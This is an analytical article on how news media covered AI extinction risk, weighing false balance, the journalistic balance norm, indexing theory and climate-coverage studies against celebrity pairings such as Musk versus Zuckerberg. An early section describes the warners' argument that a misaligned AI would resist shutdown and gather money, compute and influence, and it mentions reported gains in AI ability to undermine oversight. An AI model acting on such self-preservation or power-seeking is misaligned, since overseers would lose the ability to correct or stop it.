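# Celebrity Warners, Celebrity Skeptics and False Balance in News Coverage of AI Risk

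## The dispute over AI extinction risk and the news convention of balance

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill all humans. Since 2014, general news outlets have covered it regularly, often by quoting a famous person who considers the danger serious (a "warner") beside another who considers it negligible, remote or badly argued (a "skeptic"). A "paired story" gives the two roughly equal standing. Critics say paired stories create false balance by making the two sides look comparable when experts or evidence lean heavily one way. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what the two sides disagree about and partly on why reporters quote people in pairs.

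### What the warners claim

In the narrow version of the claim, everyone dies. The broad version, usually called existential risk, also includes outcomes in which people survive but never regain control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction, the permanent loss of civilization and irreversible disempowerment, and treats any one of them as sufficient.

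The usual argument for extinction risk begins with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing their behavior line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a finished system will pursue. A "misaligned" system, one whose goals differ from its makers' intentions, would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can achieve nothing while off. It would also have a reason to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people could no longer stop it, and they might die as a side effect of whatever it was doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues mainly that the risk need not depend on a conscious or hostile machine.

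*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who describe another route, in which several social systems gradually drift away from human influence without a single disaster marking the change. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts more weight on deliberate misuse. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argues that one can dispute any particular accident, but that nothing could be done about a person who sets out to build a dangerous system.

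The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intergovernmental review of the science, defines loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systems would need both the capabilities to bring this about and a propensity to use them. In February 2026, the report assessed that systems showed early signs of these capabilities but were below the required level, and that their ability to plan and to undermine oversight had advanced since January 2025. It says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly".

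People in the field call their estimates of the probability of doom p(doom). There is no scientific way to determine such odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and speakers differ on what doom includes. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99% or higher. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, whether through the failings of the model or those of people and governments. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put literal extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A headline that sets two of these numbers side by side may be comparing different events over different periods.

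### What the skeptics doubt

Some skeptics argue that machines of the relevant kind are decades or centuries away, that no clear path leads to them from present methods, and that work on safety now is guesswork. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared such work to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems themselves, so a long wait is a reason to start early. The objection has also lost force since Littman made it in 2015, because AI has advanced so far. Both of these surveys were written to rebut the objections they collect, so neither is a neutral guide to their strength.

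A second group of doubts concerns how AI would come to threaten people. Skeptics, including Pinker and LeCun, both introduced below, say that a machine would have drives for survival and power only if someone built them in. Warners answer with the reasoning about goals given above: a machine needs no survival instinct if staying switched on is useful for its task. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps, and that a failure at any step would prevent the outcome. The arithmetic supports him for a single scenario. If it needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. But with ten independent scenarios of that kind, the chance that at least one happens is about 27%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real scenarios would share steps, which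 lowers the total. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether catastrophe requires one particular sequence of events or could happen in many ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a concession to the skeptics, since it requires anyone who proposes a route to explain how the damage becomes permanent despite safeguards and remaining chances to recover.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, and that developers will learn from the small failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify this view as skepticism. Yet the remaining 10% is close to the estimate from Hubinger that caused alarm, though the two men were not estimating quite the same thing. Readers may therefore learn little about a person's estimate from a label such as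 "skeptic".

Other people accept that AI might be dangerous but weigh that risk against other dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' views on AI into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who argued that superintelligent AI could deal with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or climate change. If they are right, forgoing AI also carries an extinction risk.

The dispute over extinction is separate from the dispute over harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. The International AI Safety Report makes this distinction in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It says general-purpose systems are "already causing real-world harm", while further advances may bring risks that have not yet materialized. Researchers can count wrongful arrests or measure error rates by skin color,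 but they have no comparable data on extinction. A person can doubt the extinction risk and still be deeply worried about bias, and some hold that the focus on extinction draws money and attention away from bias.

### The people in the stories

Four people dominate the earlier coverage, and none was an AI researcher. Stephen Hawking, a warner, was a Cambridge physicist who worked on black holes and cosmology and had no AI business. Elon Musk, also a warner, runs Tesla and SpaceX; he invested early in the AI laboratory DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, a skeptic, founded Facebook, now Meta, which has run its own AI laboratory since 2013. He and Musk both had money in AI when they clashed over AI risk in 2017. Steven Pinker, also a skeptic, is a Harvard psychologist who studies language and the mind. He has written about neural networks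 as models of human language, but he does not build AI systems and has no known stake in a company that does.

The later coverage draws on three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade and resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He has since won a Nobel Prize in physics, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists his p(doom) as 50%. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, also warns of the risks. He co-founded an AI company, Element AI, which a larger firm bought in 2020, and now leads a nonprofit safety laboratory. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, according to Bengio and colleagues, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member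 of its advisory panel. Yann LeCun, the skeptic of the three, was chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook) until he left in late 2025 to start his own AI company.

Both warners and skeptics are suspected of commercial motives. Yampolskiy suspects skeptics in the industry of protecting their livelihoods, as tobacco and oil companies did, while Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement as fear marketing. Expertise is also of little help to an outsider deciding whom to believe. Yampolskiy would discount the views of psychologists and business executives, but also those of most AI researchers, because he thinks knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how to make it safe.

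### Where the balance norm came from

A reporter on deadline cannot resolve the dispute over AI extinction risk, but can still publish a story by following the balance norm, the newsroom convention of quoting both sides without judging between them.

*The objectivity norm in American journalism* (Schudson, 2001) cites an early argument for balance from Benjamin Franklin, who wrote in 1731 that when people differ "both Sides ought equally to have the Advantage of being heard". Franklin was explaining why a printer should not be held responsible for what his paying customers wrote. For most of the nineteenth century American newspapers were openly partisan, and as late as the 1890s a Republican paper might leave the Democratic candidate out of its news pages. Schudson dates objectivity as a moral code to the 1920s. The American Society of Newspaper Editors, founded in 1922–23, adopted canons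 at its first convention that said news reports "should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". Editors wanted rules to control their growing staffs of reporters. Reporters wanted to share in the prestige of science and to set themselves apart from publicity agents, who had multiplied since the First World War.

Newspapers are often said to have become neutral because the telegraph favored short factual dispatches, or because they could profit from readers of both parties. Schudson doubts both of these simpler explanations. Newspapers were still blatantly partisan in 1900, a generation after the wire services took hold, and William Randolph Hearst's and Joseph Pulitzer's partisan papers were among the best-selling. Schudson admits that his evidence on newspaper style comes partly from his own reading, but the sales figures count against the view that neutrality prevailed because it was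 profitable.

According to Streckfuss's *Objectivity In Journalism*, objectivity in the 1920s first meant a rigorous method of reporting, borrowed from the scientific outlook of the time and intended to correct emotional and jingoistic news. The practice that survived is less demanding and consists of quoting two sides. It suits party politics, where there are usually two leading sides and a reporter can tell who speaks for them. In a scientific dispute, someone has to decide how many sides there are and who represents each.

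The classic account of how balance serves reporters comes from the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who observed the staff of a metropolitan daily with a circulation of about 250,000. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of her 1972 article, Tuchman names three pressures on reporters: deadlines, libel suits and reprimands from superiors. A reporter typically had less than a day to learn the background of a story, gather the information and write it up. In Tuchman's example, a senator announces that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in a certain type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline and may never be able to. The reporter can establish that the senator said it, which is a fact even if the statement is false. To avoid a charge of favoring the senator, the reporter asks the secretary of defense, who denies the claim, and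 prints both statements so that readers can decide for themselves.

Tuchman calls this a "strategic ritual". It is a ritual because the routine does little to serve its supposed purpose, finding out about the missiles, and strategic because it protects the person who performs it. The English abstract of *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* says the newsman "can claim objectivity by citing procedures he has followed". Tuchman doubts that readers gain much, because several unverifiable statements with the same apparent standing invite people to pick the one they already like. Journalists had noticed the problem too. Time's *The Press*, a profile of the New York Times from the McCarthy years, observed that printing both sides sometimes confused readers and sometimes gave them a completely wrong impression.

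Extinction risk is a harder case than the missile. A file in Washington would have shown whether the senator was right, but no existing record can show whether AI will cause human extinction. That event would lie in the future, and the people best placed to estimate its likelihood disagree. A reporter who quotes a warner and a skeptic may be evading a judgment, or may be accurately reporting what is known.

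### Why famous opponents make news

The balance norm explains why a story includes two voices, but not why one of them should be Stephen Hawking's. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Reporting Rituals* traces reporters' habits, including "creating and balancing story conflict", to the partly contradictory desires to show fairness and to make news interesting.

Researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that make a story interesting to editors. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) read 711 lead stories published in ten British newspapers in November 2014 and coded each against a list of ten values they had drawn up in 2001. A story could fit several values. Bad news appeared in 442 stories, surprise in 345, powerful people or institutions in 216, and celebrity, meaning people who are already famous, in 145. Based on these results and other scholars' work, they revised the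 list and made conflict a separate value, covering controversies, arguments and splits. They kept magnitude, which covers the number of people involved and the potential impact.

A quarrel between two billionaires over whether machines will kill everyone meets nearly all of these criteria, more than a survey of a few thousand little-known researchers does. However, Harcup and O'Neill coded only published stories, not those editors rejected, so their counts cannot prove that fame or conflict got a story published. Celebrity also ranked only eighth of the ten values. It is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for choosing Hawking over an unknown specialist.

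### Indexing, the rival explanation

Newsroom habits are one explanation for the paired story. The political scientist Lance Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) suggests another. Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of voices in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. News coverage therefore includes disagreement when officials disagree, but dissent fades from it when they agree, whatever the public thinks.

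Bennett tested this on the New York Times and its coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Two coders went through all 2,148 relevant items from January 1983 to mid-October 1986 and recorded each opinion on the policy, who voiced it and which way it leaned. News stories contained 889 opinions, of which 604 came from American government officials or bodies and only 139 from domestic voices outside government, many of them presidential candidates. In 1986, resistance in the House of Representatives collapsed after a campaign that painted opponents as soft on communism. Opposition from outside government then nearly disappeared from the paper too, although polls still showed a strong majority against the policy. The study covered only one newspaper and one issue, and Bennett chose the Times as a hard test because of its liberal reputation.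 *Unamerican Views*, a comparison of how leading newspapers in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan covered the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that the hypothesis did not hold in the other three countries.

Indexing suggests that news coverage of AI risk reflected a real disagreement among prominent people, not a dispute manufactured by reporters. The theory has to be stretched somewhat to cover AI, because Bennett was writing about government and expected journalists to give the most room to people with the power to affect the outcome. Musk and Zuckerberg fit that description as heads of companies that build AI. Hawking and Pinker do not, and news values better explain their presence in the coverage. Indexing and a habit of balance also lead to different predictions. If coverage follows elites, the skeptics' share of it should shrink when prominent skeptics change their minds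 or fall silent, whereas reporters who balance out of habit will keep finding a second voice.

News coverage that fits Bennett's indexing hypothesis can still be falsely balanced. The hypothesis concerns the range of opinion among powerful people, which can differ a good deal from how opinion divides among those who have studied the question. In the contra case, coverage closely followed opinion in Congress but left out what most Americans thought.

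## What false balance means and what the charge against AI coverage claims

A news story is falsely balanced on a particular proposition when three things are true:

1. Expert opinion or evidence on the proposition is lopsided.
2. The story presents the two sides as comparable.
3. The story does not tell the audience about the lopsidedness.

Everyday definitions of false balance are looser. *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (Witynski, 2022) describes journalists who present both sides "even in cases where most credible sources fall on one side". Under that wording, a reporter might be at fault merely for quoting a dissenter.

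All three conditions are necessary. A story might give equal space to a supporter and an opponent of carbon taxes. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists this among the climate questions that have two meaningful sides, so equal space misleads nobody. A story on whether people are warming the planet might quote one dissenter near the end and explain why other scientists reject the argument. Opinion on this question is lopsided, but the story does not treat the sides as equals. A radio program might give a climate scientist and a dissenter ten minutes each, while the presenter says that about 97% of the relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. The airtime is equal, but listeners know how opinion divides. This is a form of weight-of-evidence reporting, which means quoting both sides while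 stating how experts or the evidence divide between them.

### Faults that resemble false balance

Conflict framing means telling a story as a fight. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports continual power struggles among governments, corporations, experts and citizens in three newspapers' coverage of AI. The researchers call this pattern "mediated technological drama". A reporter can frame a story this way and still make clear that one side has few experts behind it.

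Sensationalism is exaggeration, and it can occur in a story that correctly reports the split in expert opinion. For The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, editors asked five experts that question and told readers that three said no. This was honest reporting of a real division, though five people are far too few to represent a field. A New Zealand site republished the article, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, at a web address built from the headline that two out of five experts say AI will kill us all. The count is the same, but the headline exaggerates the experts' answer by changing "poses an existential risk" to "will kill us all".

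Some AI coverage has too little balance. Reporters often follow industry sources and take their claims about the technology at face value, according to Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*. Relying on famous people is also a separate problem from false balance, since a story can quote Stephen Hawking and no one else, and a story can be falsely balanced even when it pairs two unknown specialists. Baum suspects that casual remarks by celebrities help explain why misinformation about superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) is so common.

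### A simple measure

Dividing a side's share of a story by its share of the experts gives one estimate of how far the story departs from expert opinion. A result of 1 means the two shares are equal. If experts split 80 to 20 and the story splits 50 to 50, the minority gets 50/20, or 2.5 times its share, and the majority gets 50/80, or 0.625 times its share.

The measure depends on whether one counts words, quotations or speakers as the share of a story. It also ignores disclosure, so the radio program above would score badly although it informed its listeners. Single stories can easily score badly when the minority is tiny. If 3% of experts dissent, a dissenter who gets half the story has about 17 times the proportionate share, and even one sentence in twenty is 1.7 times that share. Reporters can reflect such a split only across many stories, or by stating it.

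A larger difficulty is choosing which proposition to compare expert opinion on. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 10 think AI will probably cause human extinction, 50 put the chance at about 10% and think that is high enough to deserve priority, and 40 consider it negligible. How well a story that gives a warner and a skeptic half the space each reflects expert opinion depends on whether the proposition is that AI will probably cause human extinction or that the risk deserves priority.

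| Proposition | Experts who agree | Warner's share of story ÷ share of experts | Skeptic's share of story ÷ share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause extinction | 10% | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| The chance is high enough to deserve priority | 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The story gives the warner far too much room on the first proposition and the skeptic slightly too much on the second, even though the story and everyone's estimate of the risk are the same in both cases.

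The best-known public warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in full in Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). This is a claim about priority, so someone who puts the risk at 5% could sign it. A reporter who quotes a signer opposite a skeptic who calls extinction unlikely may therefore be pairing two people who do not contradict each other. Priority is also partly a question of values. Computer scientists may know more than other people about how AI could fail, but they have no special authority on how large a risk society should accept.

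### The climate study that made the idea famous

The charge of false balance owes much of its standing to *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). Boykoff and Boykoff searched for "global warming" in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post. They found 3,543 news articles, excluding editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and sampled 636 by taking roughly every sixth one in date order.

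They coded the articles on two questions: whether human activity, as distinct from natural variation, contributes to global warming, and what to do about it. An article counted as balanced if it gave "roughly equal attention" to competing views, a phrase they took from the political scientist Robert Entman. In a pilot test, the two coders agreed 93% of the time.

On the human contribution, 340 articles were relevant:

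- 52.65% gave a balanced account.
- 35.29% presented both sides but emphasized the human contribution.
- 6.18% presented both sides but emphasized doubts about it.
- 5.88% presented only the human contribution.

Boykoff and Boykoff measured scientific opinion by the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and by those reports, balanced articles misrepresented the state of knowledge. A 1995 Washington Post article, for example, set the fears of the president of the Maldives, an island nation threatened by rising seas, against the views of skeptics who blamed a natural cycle. One skeptic, a London weather forecaster, predicted that by 2000 people would regard the man-made greenhouse theory as the scientific blunder of the century.

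The 52.65% figure is a share of the articles that discussed what causes warming. It amounts to about 179 articles, or 28% of the whole sample.

Boykoff and Boykoff blame the balance norm, but the norm was already decades old in 1988, and most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasized the human contribution to global warming. Balanced accounts became common only in 1990, a change they link to the politicization of the issue and to a small group of skeptics who had begun to organize. Government officials had also overtaken scientists as the most frequently cited sources. This timing fits indexing at least as well as it fits a long-standing norm of balance.

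Of 367 relevant articles on what to do about warming, 78.20% balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones. The authors call this biased too, because they say scientists agreed that mandatory and immediate action was necessary. The science journalist John Fleck disputed this on his blog, Inkstain. In *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), he wrote that the study failed to make its case. In a later post (Inkstain, 2008), he accepted that it had found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but still objected that it mixed up scientific findings with what people ought to do.

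Fleck's objection is a good one. Boykoff and Boykoff quote a scientists' declaration from a 1990 conference that urged "immediate actions", but their source for the claim that action should be mandatory is the 1992 climate treaty, which governments signed. Whether to make emissions cuts compulsory depends on costs and fairness as well as physics. The 52.65% result is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20% result.

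### What later climate studies found

Balanced coverage of the causes of climate change later became much rarer. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded 4,856 items published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two coders read each item independently. Of the 2,662 items with a discernible view on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (about 6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (about 4%) denied or played down the human role. The other two attributed climate change to human activity alone.

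McAllister and colleagues found false balance in 6.9% of relevant items in the New York Times and 3.9% in the Washington Post, the two newspapers that both studies covered. The comparison is imperfect because they included letters and editorials, but that is unlikely to explain most of the drop from about half. They also summarize an earlier follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff, which found that American coverage still departed from the consensus in 2003 and 2004 but that the gap narrowed in the next two years. British coverage showed no significant gap.

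Conservative newspapers were less accurate. In Canada's National Post, 71% of relevant items reflected the consensus, compared with 97% in the Toronto Star. Accuracy also varied by year, from 82% in 2010, after hackers had published climate scientists' emails, to 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. Yet other researchers had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence that the problem was continuing. Critics of AI coverage who use the climate example should say which period they mean.

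Counting people instead of claims gives a less reassuring picture. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists across about 100,000 articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles overall. In 30 mainstream outlets the two groups were almost level, with 2,482 articles for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists. An earlier study they cite found that 2% to 3% of climate researchers were unconvinced of the human role in climate change. If the two groups are treated as the two sides, the contrarians' half of the mainstream coverage was roughly 17 to 25 times their proportionate share.

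That ratio overstates the imbalance. The researchers chose the contrarians partly from lists of conference speakers and from profiles on a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were already known for speaking in public. The group also included politicians and business people. When Petersen and colleagues kept only contrarians with scientific publications, and an equal number of scientists, the scientists led in mainstream outlets by 2,235 articles to 1,619. An article can also mention a contrarian without supporting him. McAllister and colleagues cite work by Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser, who found that journalists increasingly quoted contrarians to dismiss their views.

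### The charge against AI coverage

Critics on opposing sides have applied the climate argument to AI. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that the balance norm could spread misinformation about superintelligence, as it had about tobacco and global warming. He proposed steering reporters toward questions with two legitimate sides, such as how far governments should regulate AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the charge against the warners. In her Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she criticizes a documentary for placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

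The charge has four premises, whichever side makes it:

1. Stories gave warners and skeptics parity.
2. Expert opinion was sharply unequal.
3. Reporters owed each side weight in proportion to its expert support.
4. The parity changed what the public believed.

Stories were falsely balanced if they gave unequal sides equal treatment without mentioning the inequality. Calling this a professional failing requires the premise about what reporters were obliged to do. Showing that it did harm requires the premise about public belief, since a falsely balanced story may change nobody's mind. The evidence of harm is mixed even for climate coverage. Fleck, citing the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., pointed to surveys in which Americans strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate, but a Northwestern University study that Witynski describes found that false balance can lead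 audiences to doubt a consensus.

Weiss-Blatt's article is weakest on expert opinion. She compares the credentials of two people but doesn't say how many experts take each side. Several of her other complaints would be just as serious if experts were evenly split, including her complaints that the film opens with the worst predictions and lets false claims go unchallenged.

Baum acknowledges a similar difficulty. In 2018 he wrote that there was "rather little consensus" about superintelligence, including on whether it was possible. He therefore reserved his strongest criticism for statements that are plainly false. His example is Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. A survey had identified 45 such projects. A reporter who printed Pinker's remark beside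 a warner's reply and left out the survey would have produced false balance on whether the projects existed, even if experts were evenly divided over extinction.

One version of the charge holds that skeptics are the small minority, and the other holds that warners are. They cannot both be right about the same proposition, but they can be right about different ones. In the imaginary group of 100 experts, a skeptic could fairly complain that a paired story exaggerated support for the view that extinction is probable. A warner could reply that the story understated support for making the risk a priority, though this complaint would be weaker.

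### The rival account

The alternative explanation, which indexing also suggests, is that coverage mirrored a real dispute. A June 2023 article in the Columbia Journalism Review noted that experts might not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, but that they were debating it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of leading AI companies, had just signed the extinction statement, according to Roose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. On this account, a reporter who quoted a warner and a skeptic represented expert opinion accurately, and the charge of false balance wrongly assumes that expert opinion was sharply unequal.

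However, evidence that experts disagree does not show how many are on each side, since a field can be in dispute whether it splits 95 to 5 or evenly. The signatures show that some people who build AI supported the warning, but not how many experts would have refused to sign. Choosing between the charge and the rival account requires a count of how many experts accept or reject a specific claim.

### A test case from Improve the News

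Improve the News' *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk*, which covers the 2023 warning, looks at first like a textbook example of false balance. Under the heading "The Spin", it presents the warning as "Narrative A". "Narrative B" is that AI is the future and its development should continue at the current pace. A third, the "Techno-skeptic narrative", is that experts are fear-mongering and that AGI is a long way off, if it is attainable at all.

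The site's founder, Max Tegmark, is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has himself warned about AI. He started the site as a research project and is president of both its parent foundation and the Future of Life Institute, according to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It is also the main donor to the news site, now called Verity, according to an entry for the Shorty Awards, a digital media prize. The layout is therefore unlikely to reflect hostility to the warning.

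A house format explains this better. Verity's *FAQs* says the editors review news sources' coverage and "pick the prevailing contrasting narratives". They try to present the strongest arguments for each, and they use the labels A and B as a last resort when a dispute does not fit their usual political categories, according to Verity's *Glossary*. The editors used the same three headings when another group published a letter saying that AI was not a threat. Improve the News' *Open Letter* presents the hopeful view as Narrative A and the extinction warning as Narrative B, so in both cases the view of the people who made the news came first.

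The page on the 2023 warning clearly presents the sides as comparable. Its three narratives run to about 70, 80 and 60 words, and none gives the number of experts who hold each view. The site's format puts facts in a separate part of the story, and a count of experts there would be enough disclosure. The page also has a heading for a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, but a forecast of an event doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

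Whether expert opinion was lopsided depends on the claim. The warning gets a third of the words in the narratives, so by the simple measure it is overrepresented only if fewer than a third of experts share it. But Narrative B opposes slowing development, a policy position that someone could hold while thinking extinction possible. Only the techno-skeptic narrative disputes the risk. On that narrower question, the warning and the denial get roughly equal space, and the page is falsely balanced if experts lean heavily one way and the story omits this. Anyone who calls it false balance without checking expert opinion has assumed what experts think.

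Improve the News' collection of quotations, *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, similarly doesn't indicate how many researchers would agree with each claim. It includes 20 claims from 19 people, among them the British politician Rishi Sunak and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. The claims range from Yudkowsky's view that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone to the computer scientist Andrew Ng's estimate of one in ten million.

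## Hawking and Musk against Zuckerberg and Pinker, 2014 to 2018

The BBC's report of Stephen Hawking's best-known warning about AI did not include a famous skeptic. In December 2014 the BBC interviewed him about a new version of his speech system, and he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he explained that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that people could not keep up because biological evolution is slow. The reporter then wrote that "others are less gloomy", but included only one of them, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot.

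Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". He also expected full AI within a few decades, and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. This hardly contradicted Hawking, who had said that AI could end the human race, not that it would. The reporter followed the balance norm by finding a second source, but the two men held similar views of the risk and differed mainly in tone.

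The BBC cited Elon Musk as an ally of Hawking. Musk had tweeted in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On October 24, answering an audience question at an MIT aerospace conference, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

### How Musk and Zuckerberg became a pair

Mark Zuckerberg first argued with Musk about AI in private, more than a year before their disagreement made news. On November 19, 2014, he had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with several colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. The Facebook group tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong and failed. The dinner became public in June 2018, when the New York Times published Metz (2018), *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. According to The Obsolete Newsletter,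 a freelance journalist's publication, Metz later wrote in a book that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

Zuckerberg's disagreement with Musk became news in February 2016 through an interview in the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag. Mathias Döpfner, head of the newspaper's publisher, Axel Springer, described Musk's fear that AI could one day dominate people and asked whether Zuckerberg thought this fear was valid or "hysterical". Zuckerberg replied, "I think it is more hysterical." The Italian blog Mantellini.it (2016) reproduced the exchange. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* then reported that Zuckerberg had characterized Musk's warnings as "hysterical", but did not mention that Döpfner had offered him a choice between the two descriptions.

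Zuckerberg's reasoning got less attention than the word "hysterical". He argued that machines would overtake people only if people programmed them to, and that by default machines serve their makers "unless we really mess something up", according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He conceded more here than "hysterical" suggests. Warners think that developers may well mess something up, so the two sides differ about how likely that is and how bad the result would be.

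By April 2017 reporters were treating Musk and Zuckerberg as regular opponents. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagree* (2017) drew on a Vanity Fair feature and presented them as "butting heads", this time over what counts as AI.

### The quarrel of July 2017

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017). The governor of Nevada had asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said robots would do everything better than people, but that he was worried about more than jobs. He wanted the government to regulate early, starting by finding out what researchers were doing, because he thought it would be too late once harm appeared. This account comes from National Public Radio's report,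 republished by KQED as *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. The report includes some governors' doubts about regulating an unfinished technology and Vanity Fair's remark that critics accused Musk of polishing his brand, but it quotes no AI researcher.

Eight days later Zuckerberg took viewers' questions in a live video while barbecuing in his backyard. One question about AI mentioned Musk, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Calls Out Mark Zuckerberg's 'Limited Understanding' of Artificial Intelligence*. Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and "pretty irresponsible". He added that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. On July 25 Musk tweeted: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

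The tweet led some news outlets to cover the disagreement as a fight. IOL, a South African news site, called it a "tech wizard war of words". The London newspaper City A.M. polled readers on "Who would win in a fight?", with Musk, Zuckerberg and AI as the choices (City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat*).

In the trade press, AIwire's *Regulate AI?* (2017) argued that the two men were talking about different kinds of AI at different stages of development. Zuckerberg was defending the narrow systems that companies already sold or would soon sell, while Musk was mainly worried about a general system that did not yet exist. As far as AIwire knew, Musk had not objected to medical uses. A person could consistently agree with Zuckerberg about diagnosis and with Musk about superintelligence, but coverage that presented the disagreement as a fight hid this possibility.

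An essay in Quartz argued that both men were marketing their companies and that the coverage polarized the public. A writer in Quillette (2017) was more troubled by articles that dismissed the story as silly by comparing it to the Terminator films, and called this "dangerously lazy journalism". Such ridicule differs from false balance because it denies one side a serious hearing.

### Pinker and Musk, 2018

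On a Wired podcast in February 2018, Steven Pinker compared fears about AI to the exaggerated predictions about the Y2K bug, according to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (2018). He also said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI that people would see. Musk tweeted on February 27 that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's software, and general AI.

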